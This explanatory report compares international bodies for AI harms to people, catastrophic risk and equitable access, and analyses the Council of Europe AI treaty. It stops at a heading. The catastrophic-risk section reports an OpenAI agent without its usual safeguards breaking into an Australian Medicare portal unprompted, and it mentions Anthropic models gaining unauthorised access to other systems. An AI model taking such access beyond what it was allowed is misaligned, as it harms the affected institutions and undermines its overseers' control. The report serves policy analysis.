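# Which International Bodies Suit Which AI Problems: Harms to People, Catastrophic Risk and Equitable Access

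## What do the three AI problems ask of an international body?

International AI governance is the treaties, organisations, standards and informal agreements through which states try to steer artificial intelligence across borders, often with companies and researchers. Governments and campaigners want it to address three problems. The first is harms to people, which AI systems already cause, for instance by discriminating against them or by producing decisions that nobody can explain or challenge. The second is catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control through misuse, accident or conflict. The third is equitable access, meaning a fair chance to use, study, adapt and build the technology, which many countries lack.

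Whether an international body can do much about any of these problems depends on institutional fit, meaning how well its members, powers, expertise and speed match the problem. Fit is hard to discuss in the abstract, so it helps to take one case of each problem and ask who causes it, who suffers from it, whether it crosses a border, and what a national parliament could do about it alone.

### One case of each problem

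Suppose a welfare agency buys software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud. The supplier trained the model on the agency's case files from years when investigators checked immigrant families more often than others, and so found more irregularities among them. The model therefore gives immigrant families higher scores, and the agency stops their payments. When a claimant complains, the official cannot explain why her score was high. The agency and the supplier both contribute to this harm, and the people harmed live under the same government as the agency. Even if the software comes from abroad and the supplier sells the same flawed product to many countries, each injury happens inside one legal system.

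*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) accordingly places bias and privacy among the matters that governments and companies have to settle domestically. National law can help a good deal. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must disclose automated decisions that use personal information and may significantly affect a person's rights or interests, according to the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. But a claimant will not learn from a privacy policy why the agency refused her, and many countries may have no such rule. National law also falls short where the government is the offender, or where a foreign supplier keeps the workings of its model secret and the local court cannot compel it to disclose them. An international body could help the claimant by putting pressure on her government and by setting duties for suppliers that still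 apply when their product is used in another country.

Catastrophic risk mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rulebook, defines frontier AI in much the same way. Ho and colleagues observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The fear is that a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, or that its operator could lose control of it. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited existing systems that could reinvent dangerous chemicals.

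No disaster of that size has happened, but a small incident in Australia in 2026 had some of the same features. In the early hours of 19 June an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending for OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the episode by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for tip-offs from the public.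 Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported; the tabled documents put it a month earlier.)

The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. But a company in one country had caused the breach, and a public agency in another had suffered it and did not know about it for twelve weeks. Nobody had told the agent to break in, which makes it harder to assign blame. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* reported that nobody could yet say who is liable in such cases. Other cases include three that the developer Anthropic disclosed, according to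 PBS, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Australia has responded by planning a national law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator with power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Government agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models. These measures are sensible for companies that do business in Australia and fear a fine. But they would not give Australian inspectors access to an American data centre, and a penalty would do very little good after a model had helped someone release a pathogen.

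Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage such risks even inside the state that adopts it, because people can use AI products across borders and the effects of misuse and accidents also cross them. They gave two reasons why the difficulty may grow. First, governments see large strategic gains in fast AI development, so they hesitate to restrain their own companies while rivals press on. Second, progress in hardware and algorithms keeps lowering the cost of reaching a given level of ability. They cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years, so a capability that only a few laboratories can afford today may later be within reach of many groups.

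That cost is largely the cost of compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. The access problem also starts with compute. A university department in a low-income country might want to find out how well a frontier model answers medical questions in the local language, and then build a better version. The developer sells access through an interface that returns only answers, so the researchers can test the model but cannot examine how it works. They could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but running and retraining a large model still takes more compute than the department can afford.

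No court could name a culprit for this lack of access. Ho and colleagues give three reasons why private supply may miss these researchers: products may not suit their languages, values or conditions, prices may be too high for broad use, and firms withhold deep access to protect proprietary information. Cloud computing and the chip industry behind it are also concentrated in a small number of countries. Some barriers are deliberate. By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The researchers lose out first, followed by the patients and firms who would have used their work. Their parliament can fund them if it has the money, but it cannot force a foreign company to cut its prices or open its models.

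Cheap access would not be enough either. Ho and colleagues warn of much more fundamental obstacles in education, infrastructure and the lack of local businesses able to use the technology. So the university also needs capacity building, meaning help that gives a country the skills, equipment and institutions to use and oversee AI itself. An international body that provided this help would need a large budget and many years, and would have little need for inspectors.

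### Kinds of arrangement

States can organise a response in several ways, which differ mainly in how tightly they bind members and who may join. Most of the examples below come from *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos. It covers the bodies that scholars and practitioners have proposed for AI and the older institutions they used as models.

| Kind of arrangement | How it works | Example |
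|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | States accept legal obligations towards one another, with or without an organisation to oversee them | Outer Space Treaty (1967) |
| Treaty organisation with staff | A founding treaty gives a permanent body its tasks and powers | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Soft-law instrument | States or companies agree on principles that carry an expectation but no legal duty | UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) |
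| Standards body | Experts agree on technical specifications, which companies and regulators may then adopt | International Organization for Standardization |
| Club of like-minded states | A small group with similar interests coordinates informally | G7 |
| Summit series | Governments meet at intervals and issue joint declarations | World Summits on the Information Society |
| Network of national agencies | Officials who already hold powers at home coordinate with their counterparts | Financial Stability Board |

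An arrangement's legal form does not determine how much force it has. The aviation organisation has leverage because, as Ho and colleagues note, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions it has not certified. Soft law can fill a gap while treaty talks stall, and some of it is widely used. Clubs tend to move faster because their members already agree on much, but the states left out may be harder to enlist later.

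Not everyone thinks AI needs a new international body, and Maas and Villalobos set out the alternatives. A large jurisdiction can regulate its own market and let the effects spread abroad, as in the "Brussels Effect" of European Union rules. Many international lawyers hold that existing law, including human rights law, already covers AI and only needs to be applied. Others would adapt existing organisations, which form a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with none ranked above the others. Maas and Villalobos still focus on new institutions because these might respond better to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI, but they acknowledge that states have recently preferred to extend old arrangements and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

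### The work such bodies do

*Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) recommended deciding first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions they require, and finally which organisations could perform them. In July 2023, Ho and ten co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, published a paper that did much to start the debate. It grouped eight functions into four idealised institutions, whose roles existing or new bodies could fill. Maas and Villalobos later sorted 49 proposals from the wider literature into seven models, each built around a function.

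Establishing facts comes first in both schemes. A scientific body for this purpose, usually modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), assembles what researchers know and leaves the response to governments. Ho and colleagues proposed such a body, a Commission on Frontier AI, but doubted whether the science could yet support it. For a recent IPCC assessment, 234 authors from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. Maas and Villalobos add that outside researchers often cannot get the data they need. All three problems require fact-finding, but of different kinds. The benefits claimant needs records of how automated decisions affect different groups, a government worried about weapons needs tests of what frontier models can do, and the university's government needs to know what skills and equipment it lacks.

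Norm-setting and the coordination of rules are closely related, and together they cover most of what the claimant could ask for. A norm-setting forum helps states reach a shared view of what is acceptable, while a coordinating body makes national rules compatible, helps governments put them into practice and sometimes certifies the result. Agreement on ethical standards is a known difficulty. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. Ho and colleagues would have an Advanced AI Governance Organization set standards and help implement them, but they wanted it to concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. Software that scores benefit claims would mostly fall outside its remit.

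The same organisation might also take on verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that parties keep an agreement. Ho and colleagues describe methods ranging from states reporting on themselves, to an outside body examining whether each country has adopted and enforced the right rules, to inspectors looking for large data centres and visiting them. Each step is harder to agree on than the last. Proposals for verification are especially common. Many writers refer to some kind of International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, while others borrow from the United Nations climate convention or Interpol's alerts. Verification addresses the fear that a rival will sign an agreement and then secretly break it, which Ho and colleagues connect with high-stakes agreements such as arms control treaties.

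In an emergency, states need early warning and a way to coordinate their response. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident set up such a procedure, and Maas and Villalobos consider it a promising template for AI. The Medicare case shows why, since the first warning reached Australia through a public tip-off inbox. The review also notes the concern that an international response might come too late against a dangerous system already in use. Ho and colleagues do not include emergency response among their eight functions, although a monitoring body could presumably take it on.

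Joint research pools money, machines and people, as CERN does for particle physics. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Developers might refuse that access for commercial reasons, and the project might draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most needed. Other proposals are closer to the university's concerns. LAION, an open-source research network, called for example for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors. But its plan referred to the United States and allied countries, so a university elsewhere could well be excluded.

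Distributing benefits is the function most directly related to equitable access. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries. Ho and colleagues imagined a Frontier AI Collaborative that would similarly acquire or develop AI systems and supply them to societies that the market neglects. A state might receive the technology in return for accepting safety rules, which would give it a reason to join a wider agreement. But a general-purpose model that is useful to a hospital may also be useful to a weapon-maker, so a body that distributes such models widely could also increase the risk of misuse.

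Ho and colleagues also match their eight functions to four objectives in a grid, where most functions serve, or might serve, more than one objective. Ensuring safe development and use could draw on all eight. Harmonising regulation needs only standard-setting and help with implementation, both of which safety also needs. Spreading beneficial technology requires distribution and shared knowledge of opportunities, but none of the rulemaking or monitoring functions. Managing geopolitical rivalry requires monitoring and control over inputs such as chips, and the grid marks distribution only as a "maybe". None of the four objectives mentions discrimination or a person's right to challenge a decision, so the benefits claimant must seek her remedy largely outside the scheme.

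## How can one tell whether a body suits a problem?

The same governments may agree fairly quickly on a technical standard but fail for decades to limit a weapon. Economists explain much of this difference by asking what each state must contribute and what it gains by leaving the work to others. The answers affect who must belong to an international body and what powers it needs.

### Five kinds of global public good

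*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is a global public good. Every state benefits from it, even those that did nothing to protect it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A national government can tax people to supply such goods, but AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that no world government can do the same to states.

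The economist Scott Barrett argued in his book *Why Cooperate?* that some global public goods are much easier to supply than others. The table below, shortened from one by AI Impacts, lists the five kinds he distinguished.

| Kind of good | Supply depends on | Example | Do states need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group | Diverting an asteroid | Yes, if several states supply it together | Not normally |
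| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any state | Eradicating a disease | Sometimes | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Slowing climate change | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough states take part |

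Real cases often fall between these kinds. In slides for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (2023), the economist Todd Sandler adds "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, for which the smallest and largest efforts, respectively, matter most but the others still count. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found both common in practice. Buchholz and Sandler's survey, *Global Public Goods* (2021), concluded that the way contributions combine affects both how likely a good is to be supplied and what kind of intervention is needed.

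### What one more unit of effort achieves

Suppose three states make safety efforts of 2, 5 and 9 units, and a donor has one more unit to give. The value of the gift depends on how the efforts combine.

| How efforts combine | Result now | Extra unit to the weakest (3, 5, 9) | Extra unit to the strongest (2, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| The weakest decides | 2 | 3 | 2 |
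| The best decides | 9 | 9 | 10 |

If efforts add up, the donor can give to whichever state will use the money best. If the weakest effort determines the result, help for the strongest state is wasted, and so are seven of the nine units it already spends. The donor should help the weakest state until it reaches 5. After that, two states are tied for last, and the donor has to help both. A body for this kind of problem therefore needs almost every state as a member and money for those that cannot meet the minimum alone.

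If the result depends only on the best effort, the two smaller programmes add nothing. The three states could do better by pooling their resources in one laboratory. If nothing were lost in the merger, the laboratory's effort would be 16, compared with 9 for the largest programme alone. The states would have to agree on how to share the cost, but they would not need to recruit every other country.

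### Why restraint needs checking

A mutual restraint problem is one that states can solve only if every capable state holds back from something it is tempted to do. For example, two states might each choose whether to hold back from a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

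Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) observed that when states play it only once, the lack of a central authority is fatal to the common good. Repeated dealings can help, because a state that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation later. But a government that expects one breakthrough to give it a lasting lead may not care much about losing those benefits.

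Now suppose the two states sign an agreement with a penalty for cheating. Call the chance of detection p and the penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A state that cheats while the other complies can expect 4 − pF, against 3 for complying, so cheating brings no advantage when pF is at least 1. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty must be at least 5, which is more than the payoff from racing alone, but a penalty of 2 is enough if the chance is 0.5. If there is no chance of detection, a penalty of any size has no effect.

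An agreement therefore needs both verification and enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation between rival AI powers, treats verification as a source of information about the other side and enforcement as a change in the payoff from cheating. Without either, a cautious state risks ending up with the payoff of 0. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same.

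*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification does not have to be perfect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) supports this with an example, using different payoffs, in which a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret project in time is enough to remove the incentive to start one. But a state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable if the agreement is meant to deter calculating governments, but it is alarming if a single success could be catastrophic. In the model, monitoring is also limited, since neither country will accept checks whose burden outweighs its gain from cooperating. Even with an agreement in place, both sides may race if each expects the other to.

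Faster detection would also reduce the payoff of 4 from racing alone in the game above. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state that spots cheating can immediately abandon the agreement too. If checks run almost in real time, the cheater might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage.

The taboo on using nuclear weapons in war has held since 1945 without an inspectorate, because everyone would see a nuclear explosion. AI Impacts suggested that a similar taboo could restrain the builders of superintelligent AI. But a state could train a model in secret, so a taboo on training would be much harder to uphold without inspection.

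Coordination is easier. Suppose two states are choosing a common format for reports of AI incidents, and each gets 3 if their formats match and 0 if they do not. A state that abandons the agreed format loses 3, so nobody has to inspect or threaten it. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, found that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate fairly easily. The states may still disagree over whose format to adopt. A standard that is expensive to follow also does not enforce itself in this way, since a state or company could save money by only pretending to follow it.

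### Matching the institution to the problem

Barrett's typology identifies the obstacle that states face, but it gives only a rough idea of the body that could overcome it. Oran Young, a scholar of environmental agreements, called the match between an institution and its subject the "problem of fit". For example, an agreement to protect salmon or geese cannot succeed if it leaves out a state that controls part of their migration route (Young 2002, *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems*). An institution that fits well can also stop fitting. Fishing rules in the North Atlantic worked well enough until the arrival of trawlers that could stay at sea for long periods.

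Young recommended monitoring such changes and making rules easier to adjust. Under the ozone agreement, for example, members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers without each state having to ratify the change. But he warned that special interests may find flexible rules easier to manipulate.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that institutions differ because states deliberately design them to suit the problem they want to solve. They compared institutions by membership, range of issues, centralisation of tasks, control over decisions, and flexibility. The problems included incentives to cheat, disputes over who gains, large numbers of states, and uncertainty about what others are doing or what the effects will be. For example, states that cannot see whether others comply should want a central body to collect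 information. If nobody gains from breaking a standard, states should open membership widely and need little enforcement.

Eight case studies, on subjects from trade to prisoners of war, tested these predictions. In a companion article, *Rational Design*, Koremenos and colleagues counted nearly 70 per cent of the findings as strongly positive and about 11 per cent as strongly negative. This is encouraging, although each study examined only the predictions most relevant to its case. Koremenos later used a random sample of agreements, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking, and again found that states choose detailed provisions in ways that make cooperation more likely.

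Koremenos and colleagues originally predicted that states would restrict membership when the temptation to cheat was strong, but this prediction failed in all three studies that examined it. If German factories pollute a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, for example, keeping Germany out of the agreement solves nothing, so the Dutch have to persuade or pay Germany to join. An agreement on frontier models would likewise achieve little without the states where the leading developers work, no matter how unreliable the other members thought those states were.

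### What kinds of problem does AI pose?

AI problems rarely involve only one kind of cooperation problem. *The Continent of International Law*, the research project behind Koremenos's sample, identifies twelve that recur, alone or together. Catastrophic risk combines several. Holding back from dangerous development is a mutual restraint problem. Protecting a dangerous model from theft is a weakest-link problem because a thief needs only one copy, so everyone is only as safe as the least protected participant. Barrett put the security of nuclear materials in the same class. Agreeing on a format for emergency warnings is mostly a coordination problem.

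Safety research looks like a single-best-effort problem, since one laboratory could find a method that everyone can use. AI Impacts classified the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI this way, but only when considered apart from the race between states. A developer in a hurry might ignore the method, so the remaining problem after its discovery is getting every developer to adopt it.

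Blomquist and colleagues apply three of Barrett's kinds to AI safety: aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort. They do not list mutual restraint separately, although they describe a prisoner's dilemma in which states neglect safety because they fear that rivals will put their resources into offensive AI. This omission matters for institutional design because shared standards and research funds can serve the three kinds they list but would not remove the temptation to race.

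Sharing safety research can also be risky. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which, for instance, a better understanding of a model's inner workings may help people both supervise it and build more dangerous applications. They consider testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms easier to separate from advances in capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a meeting of scientists from several regions, similarly looks for research that rival developers can share at little risk to themselves. A research body could begin with such work while states are still arguing about restraint.

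Harms to people fit the typology less well. A fair procedure for the benefits claimant protects her whether or not other countries adopt one, so much of what she needs is not a global public good. But one good method for detecting discrimination can serve many countries, and common documentation would help agencies that buy the same software. Governments may also be tempted to weaken their rules to attract developers, which brings back the restraint problem. Blomquist and colleagues recommend building up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear, aviation and food safety, partly because this keeps it clear who is responsible. None of Barrett's five kinds describes a government that discriminates on purpose, because such a government has no shared goal that better coordination could help it reach.

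Equitable access also combines different kinds of problem. Compute is not a public good, because two users cannot occupy the same chip at once and its owner can refuse either of them. A published open-weight model is much closer to one, and a single developer could supply it to everyone. Donors' contributions to shared data centres and training add up, but each donor may hope that others will pay. Skills have to be built country by country. A country without them loses out but does not limit what the others can achieve, so this is not a weakest-link problem unless the country is also handling something dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues add that poorer countries may think safety requirements will slow their development, much as they feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry.

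The same paper acknowledges that calling AI safety a global public good also has a political drawback. If everyone is responsible, the few companies and states that build frontier models may find it easier to avoid responsibility. Barrett's framework also concentrates on governments, as AI Impacts noted, while companies do most of the development. A body that suits the problem must therefore reach companies too, either directly or through the governments that regulate them.

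### Five criteria

The theory suggests five things to check when judging a body's institutional fit. They apply to each part of a problem separately, because a body may suit one part and be useless for another.

A body must first have the right members. If the problem calls for restraint, they must include every state capable of the dangerous activity, which may be only a few. A weakest-link problem requires nearly everyone who could be the weak point, while a problem that a single best effort can solve requires only those who can pay for it and do the work. Getting the right members is especially hard for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's observation that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. A body made up of willing members may therefore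 lack the ones it most needs.

The second criterion is whether the body can get the information it needs. Young separated assessment, which studies how a natural system behaves, from monitoring, which tracks what people do to it. A scientific panel could assess the risks of frontier models from published research without knowing whether a particular state was secretly training one. For harms to people, a welfare agency or a supplier may hold the crucial records and may not want to release them.

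The third is authority, the power to do what the problem requires, which might be to bind members, penalise them or spend money. A body can rely on others for some of this power. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the anti-bribery convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, relies on national courts to punish companies, while a central inspection system checks that states police their own firms. The World Trade Organization judges disputes but leaves retaliation to the injured state. For equitable access, authority mostly means having a budget, and a body that only coordinates may need hardly any authority.

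The fourth criterion is relevant expertise. Young proposed that two UN agencies jointly run a global environmental monitoring programme, because one knew more about natural systems and the other about economic and social change. AI problems also require different kinds of expertise. Someone who can test whether a model would help to make a weapon may know little about discrimination law, or about what a university needs to run its own computing centre.

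The last consideration is speed, and how much is needed varies greatly between problems. The parties to an agreement may have only months, or less, to respond to a secret training project, whereas a programme to train engineers can take years and still succeed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency and reports the common criticism that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. The ozone agreement suggests a partial answer, since a treaty that took years to negotiate can still contain rules that its members can change quickly.

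A body's strength under one heading cannot always make up for weakness under another. Excellent inspectors are of little use if no state will let them in, and a large budget cannot make up for the absence of the state that causes the danger. The criteria are also hard to measure. Vatn and Vedeld (2012), in *Fit, Interplay, and Scale*, accepted that Young's concepts have practical appeal but found problems with their definitions, the overlap between them and their use in empirical research. Comparing bodies in words, with reasons, is therefore safer than scoring them.

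### Do power and habit matter more than fit?

Many scholars doubt that institutions take their shape from the problems they are meant to solve. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, regard institutions as little more than tools of strong states. In *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, Duffield (2003) accepted much of Koremenos and colleagues' approach but thought it neglected power and interests. The definition Koremenos and colleagues use covers negotiated institutions and so leaves out those that strong states impose. Six of the eight case studies also involved disputes over who gains, where one would expect power to matter most. Koremenos and colleagues themselves concluded that power needs fuller analysis.

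The handling of patents shows why it is hard to tell whether a body suits a problem. The World Intellectual Property Organization seemed the obvious place to deal with them, but states moved the issue to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement. The countries that made this seemingly sensible choice were those that produce most patents, and they had the most to gain from strict enforcement.

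Another obstacle is inertia. Young argued that institutions are "sticky", meaning that they last even when everyone can see that they work badly. Reform may benefit all members while nobody wants to take on the burden of it, and those who hold rights under the old rules will fight to keep them. Koremenos and colleagues gave the example of Japan and Germany, which have been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that left them without permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Many of the bodies now taking on AI likewise have members and voting rules that were settled for earlier problems.

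These objections are strong against the claim that function explains where institutions come from, but much weaker against the claim that fit helps to predict how well institutions work. Powerful companies may have shaped a fishing agreement, and habit may have kept it in place, but it will still fail if it cannot keep up with changes in fishing methods. Cod stocks off eastern Canada collapsed in the 1990s after the mismatch between rules and fishing methods had become severe. That mismatch was a reason to expect trouble, even though fishing interests and inertia may explain why nobody corrected the rules in time.

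The evidence for this reply is limited. As Duffield noted, the Rational Design project set out to explain the form of institutions, not their effects, so its 70 per cent figure is little evidence of how well they perform. Young selected his cases as illustrations. A misfit is also easy to find once an institution has failed, so one should settle what a problem requires before looking at a body's record. The judgement should also take account of power, because a body may have the right members and ample authority on paper, but its strongest members may not let it use that authority, and dissatisfied states may build a rival.

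## Can human-rights treaties and ethics agreements deal with bias and opacity?

Most countries had laws against discrimination long before welfare agencies began to score claims with software, so international efforts to deal with AI's harms to people mostly try to apply existing human rights. The most ambitious effort is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that also covers democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council has 46 European member states, is separate from the European Union, and includes the European Court of Human Rights.

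The Council's members drafted the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Parties must make sure that the human rights they already recognise still work when an AI system is involved. No provision is meant to create new rights, as the Council of Europe (2024) notes in the explanatory report that accompanies the text. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it often shows what the drafters had in mind more clearly than the short, general articles do.

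### Agencies, companies and exemptions

Under Article 3, each state that joins must apply the treaty to AI systems used by public authorities at every level of government and by companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. It must address the risks either way. The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but it may amend the declaration at any time.

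Three signatories have made such declarations, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces them in full. The table compares what the declarations would mean for a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

| Signatory | Declared approach to companies | What the job applicant could expect |
|---|---|---|
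| European Union | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations through the EU's AI Act, with other EU law contributing | Whatever protection the Act and related EU laws give |
| Norway | Apply the principles and obligations to private actors, with no particular law named | The same treaty standards as for a public agency, once Norway has ratified |
| Ukraine | Take "other appropriate measures", which the declaration does not specify | Unclear until Ukraine chooses its measures |

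Norway's promise is the plainest. The EU's is easier to check because it cites a specific law, but the EU can amend that law and so change the protection without changing its declaration. Ukraine has kept the most freedom. The other 18 signatories have not yet made declarations, which the treaty requires by the time they ratify.

The treaty has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although other international law still covers them. The treaty does cover ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. It excludes national defence, in wording that the drafters took from the Council's founding statute. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The treaty would thus mostly not cover an army's command system or a frontier model still in a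 developer's laboratory, so it is poorly suited to dealing with catastrophic risk.

A less conspicuous clause could matter more for harms to people. It lets a federal state reserve the right to accept the treaty's obligations only as far as its constitutional division of powers between central and regional government allows. The treaty still applies to the central government, but where welfare is a regional matter, the central government may only have to recommend the rules to regional authorities and encourage them to act.

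### A refused claim under the treaty

Suppose the benefits claimant whose family received a high fraud score lives in a state that has ratified the treaty, and the treaty is in force. The treaty then covers the welfare agency as a public authority, and the supplier because it works under contract to the agency. Its explanatory report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human-rights violations.

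Her protection should begin before she applies. Article 16 requires the state to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights throughout a system's life. These must take account of how severe and likely the harm is and, where appropriate, the views of the people who might suffer it. They must also include monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, tests before first use. A test on old case files could have shown that immigrant families were getting higher scores, and an auditor might then have traced the difference to the investigators' habits. The research exemption would not help the supplier much because, according to the explanatory report, a system that reaches users should in principle comply with the treaty, including in how the supplier designed and developed it.

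But the state can limit assessments to certain categories of system, and it decides for itself whether a use is so incompatible with human rights that it needs to be banned.

If the agency stops her payments anyway, Article 14 comes closest to what she needs. The state must ensure that the agency documents relevant information about the system and, where appropriate, makes it available to her. The information must be sufficient for her to contest the decision, and she must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, and the explanatory report suggests that these include review by a person with the necessary competence, training and authority. An official who can only read out her score would probably not qualify.

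However, these duties apply only to systems that "significantly" affect human rights, and the right to enough information for a challenge applies only if the system at least "substantially informed" the decision. Each state decides what these words mean, consistently with its human-rights obligations. The agency could argue that the score merely sent her file to an investigator, who made the decision. The explanatory report also allows information to be withheld for reasons of public order, security or other important public interests, so the agency could refuse to publish its fraud indicators on the grounds that this would help fraudsters.

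Her complaint would go to a national oversight body. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one that is independent and has the powers, expertise and resources to do its job, which would be real progress in a country that has none. But if that body rejects her complaint, or the government underfunds it, the treaty gives her no international court or committee to turn to.

The treaty does create a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. A campaign group might bring up the claimant's case at a hearing, but the Conference's recommendations are not binding and it could not order the agency to pay her.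 Another government could start a dispute on her behalf, though few are likely to do so over a stranger's benefit payments. If one did, the two states would have to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The Council of Europe expects the Conference's findings to help ensure compliance. But Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported critics' view that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes. The critics are right about enforcement at the international level. The treaty could still have some force domestically, because the claimant's lawyer could cite a binding obligation against an agency that refuses to explain itself.

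### One ratification out of five

Nobody can rely on the treaty yet because it is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the EU, and one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May. No further ratification was known by early December.

The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from members. Four more signatories must ratify, and at least three of them must be members. The treaty would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

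Some secondary accounts get this wrong. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of Britain, France and Norway, and would enter into force that November. But Britain and Norway had only signed, and the database does not list France even as a signatory in its own right.

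Ratification is slow partly because governments want to prepare their laws first. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, and the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* said a draft law would be ready for consultation by the end of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the federal communications office OFCOM, now puts the consultation in spring 2027. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, while industry standards and voluntary commitments are meant to cover the rest.

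When Britain signed the treaty, the Ministry of Justice said it would strengthen existing laws, for example against biased data and unfair outcomes, the Law Gazette reported. Nearly two years later, a member of the House of Lords was still asking when the government intended to ratify it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Political support is stronger in the EU, where the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions.

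A treaty that starts slowly won't necessarily fail. The Council's 1981 data protection convention took more than four years to enter into force, but all 46 members and nine other states have since ratified it. AI systems, however, have changed a great deal even in the two years since the signing in Vilnius.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

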